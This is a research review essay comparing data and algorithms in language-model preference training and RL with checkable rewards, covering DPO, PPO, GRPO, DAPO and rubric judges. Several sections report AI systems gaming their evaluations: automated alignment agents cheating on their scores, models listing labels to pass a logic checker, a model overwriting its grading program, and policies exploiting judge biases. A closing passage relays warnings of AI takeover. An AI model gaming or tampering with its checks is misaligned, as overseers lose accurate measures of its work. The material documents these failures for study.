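This evidence is much less favorable to the idea that better data brings larger gains than better algorithms. The agents had no stronger model to learn from, and about three-quarters of their methods used the target model's own responses. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the objective or the data in one run, the objective mattered more, and larger training sets didn't raise the scores. With a fixed and fairly reliable evaluation, new methods still had plenty of room to improve results.

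But a second experiment succeeded with data alone. Claude Sonnet 5 could write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The search used the same Petri audit that produced the final score, which probably inflated the result. To guard against one kind of false progress, Chen and colleagues rejected any data that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

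A review of all 1,601 attempts also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39. In 26 of those, they resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports less encouraging results from three such projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. The metrics often failed to capture the purpose of the task, and researchers who read through the agents' output often got a wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that on research that is hard to supervise, agents could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, without intending to deceive. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence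 than one. The success with ten measurable failures doesn't answer this argument, because benchmarks rather than people's opinions determined which methods had worked.

### Can AI help people judge?

The main proposed remedy is to give the judge an AI assistant. Wen and colleagues list several ways a model can help, such as splitting a task into parts that are easier to check, writing test cases, criticising an answer, or debating another model. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, so each can strengthen its case by exposing the other's errors, and the judge only has to decide which argued better.

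Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges couldn't read the passage, but the debaters could quote from it, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Language model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

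This is a large improvement, but the judges without a debate saw only the question and the two answers, so some of the gain comes simply from reading relevant quotations. The task also suits debate unusually well because quotations can be checked against the passage. Two models debating a research proposal would have no such text to cite. The experiment measured how well people judge, but not what a policy learns from training on their verdicts for a long time. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of AI assistance have tested it on the subtle, misleading errors that RLHF may produce.

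Chen and colleagues already depend on AI assistance, because no person could have read 1,601 long records of agents at work. Their total of 39 cheating attempts includes only those that the monitor flagged and a second reading confirmed, and they don't report how many it missed. Claude Opus 4.8 did the second reading and also powered the agents.

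## When does the choice of algorithm matter?

The best evidence that algorithms matter comes from experiments that compare two methods using the same preference pairs, where only the online method, such as PPO, also learns from new responses. A reward model trained on the same pairs scores those responses, so the online method gets no extra information about what people prefer. If the preference judgements were the only bottleneck, both methods should perform about equally well.

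Online methods usually do better, but by very different amounts. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points, while Li found a lead of about 9 points for one version of GRPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF with PPO and with DPO. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

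The difference was far larger on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems whose solutions are checked with test suites. A fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%. After DPO, the model solved none of them and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Noisy labels can't explain the collapse, because the datasets record which programs are correct.

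PPO needed careful tuning, however. On the introductory problems in APPS, a basic version of PPO cut the share solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one raised the share to 44.4%. Iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own labelled responses, reached 34.2%, which is better than basic PPO but worse than the tuned version.

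### Five explanations for the gap

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss both online and offline, which removed the difference in loss between PPO and DPO. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets and later judged the results. The policies and the proxy preference model, which labelled fresh responses for the online runs, each had 770 million parameters.

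The online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The lead was clearest for summarising and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain the lead, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline policies and only one for the online policies. They then tested five explanations.

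| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses cover more text | Train offline on every pair from the online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
| Policies are worse than preference models at ranking responses | Compare each policy's ranking accuracy with its win rate | Policies did rank less accurately, but accuracy didn't predict win rates |
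| The loss pushes rejected responses down | Train only on the preferred response in each pair | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

If an offline method trains on an online run's pairs in their original order, it makes the same updates and ends with the same policy. Shuffling all the pairs removes most of the benefit, although a little shuffling does no harm. A pair apparently helps most when the policy trains on it while still generating similar text.

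The offline method learned little from pairs written by the finished online policy, even though that policy wrote much better responses than the starting policy. Pairs in which the starting policy had written at least one response worked better. This fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the preferred responses matters most.

These tests show that none of these factors explains the whole gap by itself, but two of them could still produce it together. Tang and colleagues measured win rates on prompts from the training data, so the gap may be larger or smaller on new prompts.

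### A response that nobody compared

One likely weakness of offline training is that it has no direct control over responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that DPO can move probability to unlabelled responses without raising its loss. Suppose that a fine-tuned model writes response A 49.5% of the time, B 49.5% and C 1%, and that the only label marks A as better than B. DPO's loss is equally low for a policy that always writes A and for one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90%. Xu and colleagues give a version of this example in which the starting policy never writes C.

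PPO would sample C during training, so both the reward model and the KL penalty would affect C's probability. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.70 for the policy that always writes A and 3.89 for the one that mostly writes C. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.07 and 0.39. PPO's objective is therefore higher for the first policy unless the reward model scores C at least 0.35 above A. No label rules out that mistake, so PPO is safer here but can still fail.

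Yuda Song and colleagues prove a general version of this advantage. They assume that the reference policy wrote the offline pairs, and they measure coverage by the largest factor $\kappa$ by which a trained policy raises the probability of any response:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \kappa$$

The argument has three steps.

1. Training on the pairs makes the learned reward accurate on average for the reference policy's responses, with a mean squared error of $\epsilon$. For DPO, this is the implicit reward.
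2. The trained policy writes some responses up to $\kappa$ times as often, so errors on those responses count for more. The policy's shortfall from the best one is at most of order $\kappa\sqrt{\epsilon}$.
3. DPO's loss doesn't limit how far the policy moves on text outside the data, so $\kappa$ must hold for every possible policy. An online method needs it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

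That KL limit follows from the training objective. If the reward model's scores $\hat r$ lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy for the penalised objective must do at least as well as the reference policy, which pays no penalty:

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] \;\le\; 2R$$

The online guarantee is therefore never worse than DPO's and can be much better. But it can still be weak, because even a policy within the KL limit may produce a rare response far more often than the reference policy does. The proof also has DPO fail by reaching an infinite KL divergence, which requires a response that the reference policy never produces. A language model normally gives every response some probability, so real failures are less extreme.

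A more practical test is to add only a KL penalty to DPO. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, trains on the offline pairs with DPO and samples new responses only to compute this penalty, without labeling or scoring them. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO does better still in similar experiments, so KL control probably explains only part of its advantage over DPO.

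Raising the probability of an unseen response isn't always a mistake. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 shared features and included only 50 of the responses in the comparisons. The best response was among the 50 left out, and both DPO and an online method correctly raised its probability. In another simulation, the responses shared no features, and DPO still raised the probability of the unseen ones on average, even though there was no evidence that they were good. Pessimism is another way to guard against such errors.

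### When judging is easier than writing

Coverage doesn't explain how a reward model can help when all its information comes from the preference pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it doesn't help under ideal conditions. If reward models and policies can express exactly the same rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, then fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the pairs.

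Their experiments with Pythia models and Reddit summaries gave a different result, with online DPO's win rate 10 to 12 points higher. Both methods used the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of updates. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair.

Swamy and colleagues think that the reward model helps because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than working out which way to turn at every junction. A network can learn to judge from fewer examples, and online training then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward.

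Two findings support this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. And when Swamy and colleagues made the reward model compute its score from token probabilities, as DPO's implicit reward does, it ranked new pairs less accurately despite learning from the same data.

If this account is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, online training added about 1 point at most. They also used ROUGE-L as the true reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. Judging a summary this way requires having the person's summary, and a model that had it could copy it. Online training added nothing in this test.

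The account is plausible for summarising, but both results also fit other explanations. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than longer ones, so offline pairs cover them better. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the human-written summary can give the policy little useful feedback, whichever explanation is right.

### When DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent

The equivalence also fails if the networks can't represent what they need to learn. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out which method performs better in that case in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. RLHF here means fitting a reward model and then training the policy against it.

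| What the networks can represent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO tie |
| The true reward only | RLHF finds the best available policy, while DPO can do worse, even online |
| The best policy only | DPO finds it, while RLHF can do worse |
| Neither, but both networks can express the same rewards | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, and one network is more expressive | Either can win |

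Shi and colleagues argue that policies fall short more often than reward models, which would favour RLHF. They also show how limited data can favour it when both networks are expressive enough. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can learn that part directly. A policy choosing the first token must also allow for what it's likely to write next, which can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and minor factors, the errors compare as

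$$\text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{reward model: at most } \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}$$

If $k = 10$ of $d = 10{,}000$ features matter, the error expressions give 0.5 for DPO and 0.07 for the reward model at $n = 20{,}000$ comparisons. DPO's expression falls faster with more data and becomes the smaller of the two after about a million comparisons. A slower way of fitting the reward model has an error of about $k \log d/n$, which stays below DPO's for any amount of data.

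Shi and colleagues tested the theory on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with safety data. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. When they weakened only one network, the results matched the table. The table shows a tie when both are at full strength, but reinforcement learning beat online DPO in that case, and its lead grew with the scale of the rewards. Real optimisation is imperfect, so methods that tie in theory may perform differently in practice.

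*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence also depends on the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy is 100 times as likely to write the brusque reply as the courteous draft. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the draft's odds by only about 7.4, so it is still about 14 times as likely to write the brusque reply. DPO's loss can therefore fall while the policy still favours the worse response. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases.

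That conclusion seems too strong. The policy that still favours the brusque reply is the optimum for RLHF, and DPO reaches the same policy with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Shi and colleagues' proof that the two methods tie requires no condition on the starting policy. The example better illustrates the risk of combining a poor starting policy with a strong KL penalty, with either method.

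Yang and colleagues' remedy, a loss called CPO, may still be useful. It requires a larger margin between the two responses than DPO does. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same pairs, it raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 28.9% to 32.6% and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.1% to 26.6%.

### Fresh responses can be worse

Online training is also limited by what the policy can already write. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used pairs of either existing UltraFeedback responses or the model's own. The same preference model labelled all the pairs, so the judge didn't vary.

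| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Existing responses | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing responses, then existing again | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing responses, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from existing ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from existing ones. But after a round on existing responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a round on its own responses and only 3 from another round on existing ones. Phi-2 never did better with its own responses, though its scores are so low that chance could explain much of the difference.

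Sun and colleagues divide training into two stages. A model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and later high-quality ones to refine what it has learned. A simpler explanation leads to much the same advice. If a policy writes only poor responses, ranking them provides no good examples to learn from, whereas the existing pairs include text from better models. The Llama model had already been through preference training before the experiment, while Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning.

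### Is the gain from fresh sampling a gain from data?

Defenders of the bottleneck claim can answer that most of these results are about data. Swamy and colleagues kept the loss fixed and changed only the pairs, as did Sun and colleagues. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the offline method matched the online one when it received the same pairs in the same order. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on a safety dataset, a model trained with DPO on existing pairs gave safe responses 71.8% of the time. Relabelling the model's own responses and repeating DPO raised this to 99.9% by the third round, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but PPO's responses were still considerably more helpful.

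This defence can't fail if data is defined broadly enough, but the bottleneck claim is about the quality of judgements, and online training in these experiments needed no new human judgements. The shuffled pairs are a particular problem for the defence, because shuffling kept the dataset's content and removed its timing, which only a running algorithm can provide. HyPO is also a problem, since its fresh responses had no labels and served only to control the policy.

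The results also count against the strong version of the ceiling reading. Online training scored 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO with the same labels, so offline DPO was well short of the best result those labels allowed. The results don't show that a better algorithm would help more than better labels.

Swamy and colleagues' online pairs differed from the offline pairs in more than the source of the text. A reward model labelled them instead of people, and each pair had a wider contrast because it contained the best and worst of 25 summaries. In another test, where the fine-tuned model had written all the offline pairs and GPT-4o had labelled them, one online round from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. Much of the first-round advantage may therefore come from training on the starting policy's own text, which a team can collect in advance. A further online round, starting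 from the DPO policy, still helped.

An experiment to separate the effects of the data and the algorithm would use the same human labels, starting policy, prompts, number of updates, tuning effort and final evaluation in every run, and score all responses with one reward model. It would independently vary the source of the responses, when the policy trains on them, and the update rule. Further runs would improve the human labels, to compare that gain with the gains from the other changes.

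Tang and colleagues came closest, since they varied the text, its order and the loss. Shuffled pairs from the online run barely helped with the IPO loss, but the same kind of shuffled data matched online training when the loss used only preferred responses. How much of the gain comes from the data therefore depends on the algorithm. However, their gold model labelled every original pair, so they couldn't compare fresh sampling with better labels.

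Swamy and colleagues varied the number of labels by training on increasing shares of the preference dataset. Online training's lead stayed at 10 to 12 points, so more labels of the same kind did not make up for the lack of fresh sampling.

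## What happens when the reward can be checked automatically?

If unreliable judgements hold RLHF back, progress should speed up once a reliable check replaces them. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare an answer with the known one or run code against a test suite. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no preference labels or reward model, and many recipes also drop the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a check against a known answer, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves.

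### One problem, eight attempts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It asks how many whole numbers $n$ above 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Any $n$ that divides 24 works, and the divisors above 1 are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7. One training step with GRPO could go like this:

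1. The policy writes eight solutions. Two end in 7 and six in something else, such as 8, which comes from counting $n = 1$.
2. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with 7. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. The update makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable.

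The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess of 7 gets the same reward as a proof. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

Training with automatically checked rewards can produce very large gains, while most changes to preference training gain a few points. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which had only been pre-trained, from near 0% to 50% on the AIME 2024 competition. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), training on the hardest level of MATH problems raised accuracy from 11% to 56%.

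This supports the bottleneck claim, but the tasks changed along with the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Some of the gain also comes from a low starting score. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved none of the MATH-500 problems with one popular prompt format and 69% when it saw only the question. Training that starts from the unsuitable format first has to recover performance the model already had without it.

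### Where DAPO's 20 points came from

An accurate check didn't make the rest of the recipe unimportant. The DAPO team's first run, with plain GRPO, scored only 30 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. To close the gap, the team changed the objective. For a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to one prompt, DAPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)A_i\Big), \qquad 0 < \text{number correct} < G$$

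Here $|y_i|$ is the length of a response in tokens. The function "clip" holds the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between the two limits, and taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms has the same effect as PPO's rule. GRPO averages within each response before averaging across responses, while DAPO gives every token in the group the same weight. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so unlikely tokens can gain more probability. The condition on the right discards prompts that the policy always or never solves, and the algorithm samples others until the batch is full.

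The team also changed the reward for responses that hit the length limit. Previously, a sound solution counted as wrong if it was cut off.

| Change, added in this order | AIME 2024 score | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore responses that hit the length limit | 36 | Reward |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | Update rule |
| Penalise very long responses gradually | 41 | Reward |
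| Weight all tokens equally | 42 | Update rule |
| Replace prompts with all right or all wrong responses | 50 | Choice of prompts |

Changes to the update rule added 3 of the 20 points, and changes to the reward added 9. The remaining 8 came from choosing prompts, which could count as data or as algorithm, because the policy has to be run to find out which prompts it always solves. The order of the changes may also affect how much each appears to add. Still, a large part of the improvement came from cleaning up the reward, even though the answer key was exact and the team had already rewritten its problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check easily.

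Liu and colleagues corrected GRPO in a simpler way, called Dr. GRPO. It removes two divisions from the objective, one by the length of the response and one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)\tilde A_i\Big), \qquad \tilde A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

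Dividing by length gives each token in a wrong 2,000-token answer a quarter of the downward push of a token in a wrong 500-token answer, so the policy learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 at $p = 50\%$ and 0.3 at $p = 10\%$, so the division increases the harder problem's weight by a factor of 1.7 relative to the other's. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ and Dr. GRPO the average of $p$. Both averages are highest when the policy solves every problem, but they prioritise problems differently during training.

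In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter, which saves computation. Accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

### Changes to the final level and changes to speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate these two kinds of improvement. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, and fitted each run with a curve. If $R_0$ is the initial pass rate on held-out problems and $C$ the computing power spent, the pass rate is

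$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The curve levels off at $A$. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods start at 30% with $B = 2$. The first has a final level of 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a final level of 60% and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The first leads by 40% to 36% after 1,000 hours but trails by 49% to 54% after 4,000, so someone who compared them only at 1,000 hours would choose the method with the lower final level.

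| Change | Final level | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A newer loss, CISPO, in place of DAPO's | Much higher | Somewhat better |
| 32-bit precision in the model's last layer | 0.52 → 0.61 | No clear gain |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Generating new text while training continues | Similar | Much better |
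| Normalising advantages as GRPO or Dr. GRPO does | Similar | Similar |

The gain from the precision fix is surprising because the fix changes neither the data nor the loss. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different token probabilities, and this mismatch distorts the ratio $\rho$. Fixing it raised the final performance level by 9 points with the same problems and answer key. The earlier runs had therefore been levelling off well below what the reward signal allowed, which counts against the strong version of the claim that the signal sets the ceiling.

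But these effects depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time. Most versions ended at about the same level, including the one with DAPO's loss and the one without the precision fix. The changes apparently protect against some of the same problems, so replacing one part of a sound recipe barely lowers the final level, though adding that part to a fragile recipe might raise it a lot.

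The final level is an estimate whenever a run stops before the curve flattens. Khatri and colleagues tested their estimate by predicting the rest of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first half, and the prediction held up. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training budgets end long before the plateau, and that a straight line in $\log C$ fits that range about as well as the curve does. The Khatri study also can't show whether data or algorithms matter more, because nearly all of its runs used the same set of problems.

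The starting model had a larger effect than many of these choices. A bigger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Pre-training matters as well as size. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the open model OLMo, taken from different stages of its pre-training. Both began at 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same training on correct answers, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Liu and colleagues also found that a small Llama model gained very little from reinforcement learning until they gave it more pre-training on mathematics.

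This is partly because a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and without a correct answer, training has nothing to reinforce.

### Random rewards that raised scores

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

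| Response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The effect mostly disappeared with other models. Random and wrong rewards barely improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points from the weaker rewards on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Correct rewards were clearly better on that test.

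Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so pushes each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping upsets this balance and reinforces habits the model already has. One such habit is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, although the model can't run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Without clipping, the outcome varied randomly between runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping and argues that stronger models gain because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

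Wu and colleagues blame contaminated benchmarks. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released later, neither completed any problem word for word. A related Qwen model completed the problem about $2^{24}$ from its opening words and gave the answer, 7. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards reliably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

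The prompt format could also explain much of the gain. In Liu and colleagues' tests, removing Qwen's standard format raised this model's MATH-500 score from 50.6% to 69.0% without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues also saw gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They trained two versions of OLMo 2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. One version came from the end of pre-training and the other from shortly afterwards, when training on more carefully chosen text had begun. When the later version had written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

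However, the results of this training vary widely between runs. With responses from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average across 16 runs, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. That run accounts for nearly all of the average gain, since the other 15 must have gained less than half a point each on average. Reporting only the best run would make the training method look much more effective than it was on average.

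So a higher score on MATH-500 doesn't show that the reward was any good, at least with a Qwen model. This weakens the evidence from many studies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checks and found that 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used Qwen models.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Automatic checks also make mistakes. A program that compares text may reject 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested widely used maths checkers only on answers equivalent to the correct one. Across four settings, the checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of them.

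Random mistakes matter less than one might expect. If a check wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When the error rates are equal, this is the same factor, $1 - 2e$, as for flipped preference labels. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance isn't universal.

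More accurate checkers also brought only small gains in these studies. One that was far more accurate than a standard program improved the trained policy by 0.8 points, and two other improved checkers added between 2.3 and 2.8 points. Once a checker is mostly right, making it more accurate may help less than improving other parts of the training setup.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a rule that explained a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the labels were correct, so trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks, though a stricter checker stopped such answers from passing.

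In another experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was trained on programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end of training, 99.9% of its attempts exploited this, and it solved only 1.2% of the problems. Penalising attempts in which the model's internal activity resembled its activity when cheating cut exploitation to 24.9% of attempts and raised the share of problems solved to 12.0%. The model was most likely to start cheating when it rarely earned reward by solving problems honestly, as often happens on hard problems.

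Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, gave a much broader warning in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, summarises his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The small experiments above can't confirm this forecast, but they do show that ordinary training can lead models to game their grading, which is where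 the forecast starts.

### Tasks without an answer key

Most requests to a chatbot have no known answer. The usual substitute is a rubric, which lists what a good response should contain. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might include points for recommending urgent care and for asking about other symptoms. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

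*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions, then had three leading models from different developers judge the results. With a weak training judge, the reward rose a lot, but the three leading models found little of that improvement. The policies learned, for example, to meet half of a two-part criterion or to hint at a point without making it. On the medical questions, Gupta and Joshi report that the share of newly credited criteria that the policy hadn't really met grew from 39% to 65% during training.

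A strong judge prevented that trend but not the underlying problem. Judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. A more accurate judge only applies the same rubric more faithfully. The judges without the rubric were also language models, so the 78.4% may partly reflect their own preferences.

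Policies can also find a judge's biases without being given a description of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants biases in the judge. In experiments of this kind, Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

One proposed defence is to vary the reward during training so that a policy can't rely on a fixed template (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026). Better rubrics also help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, policies scored 35.9 when trained with rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them.
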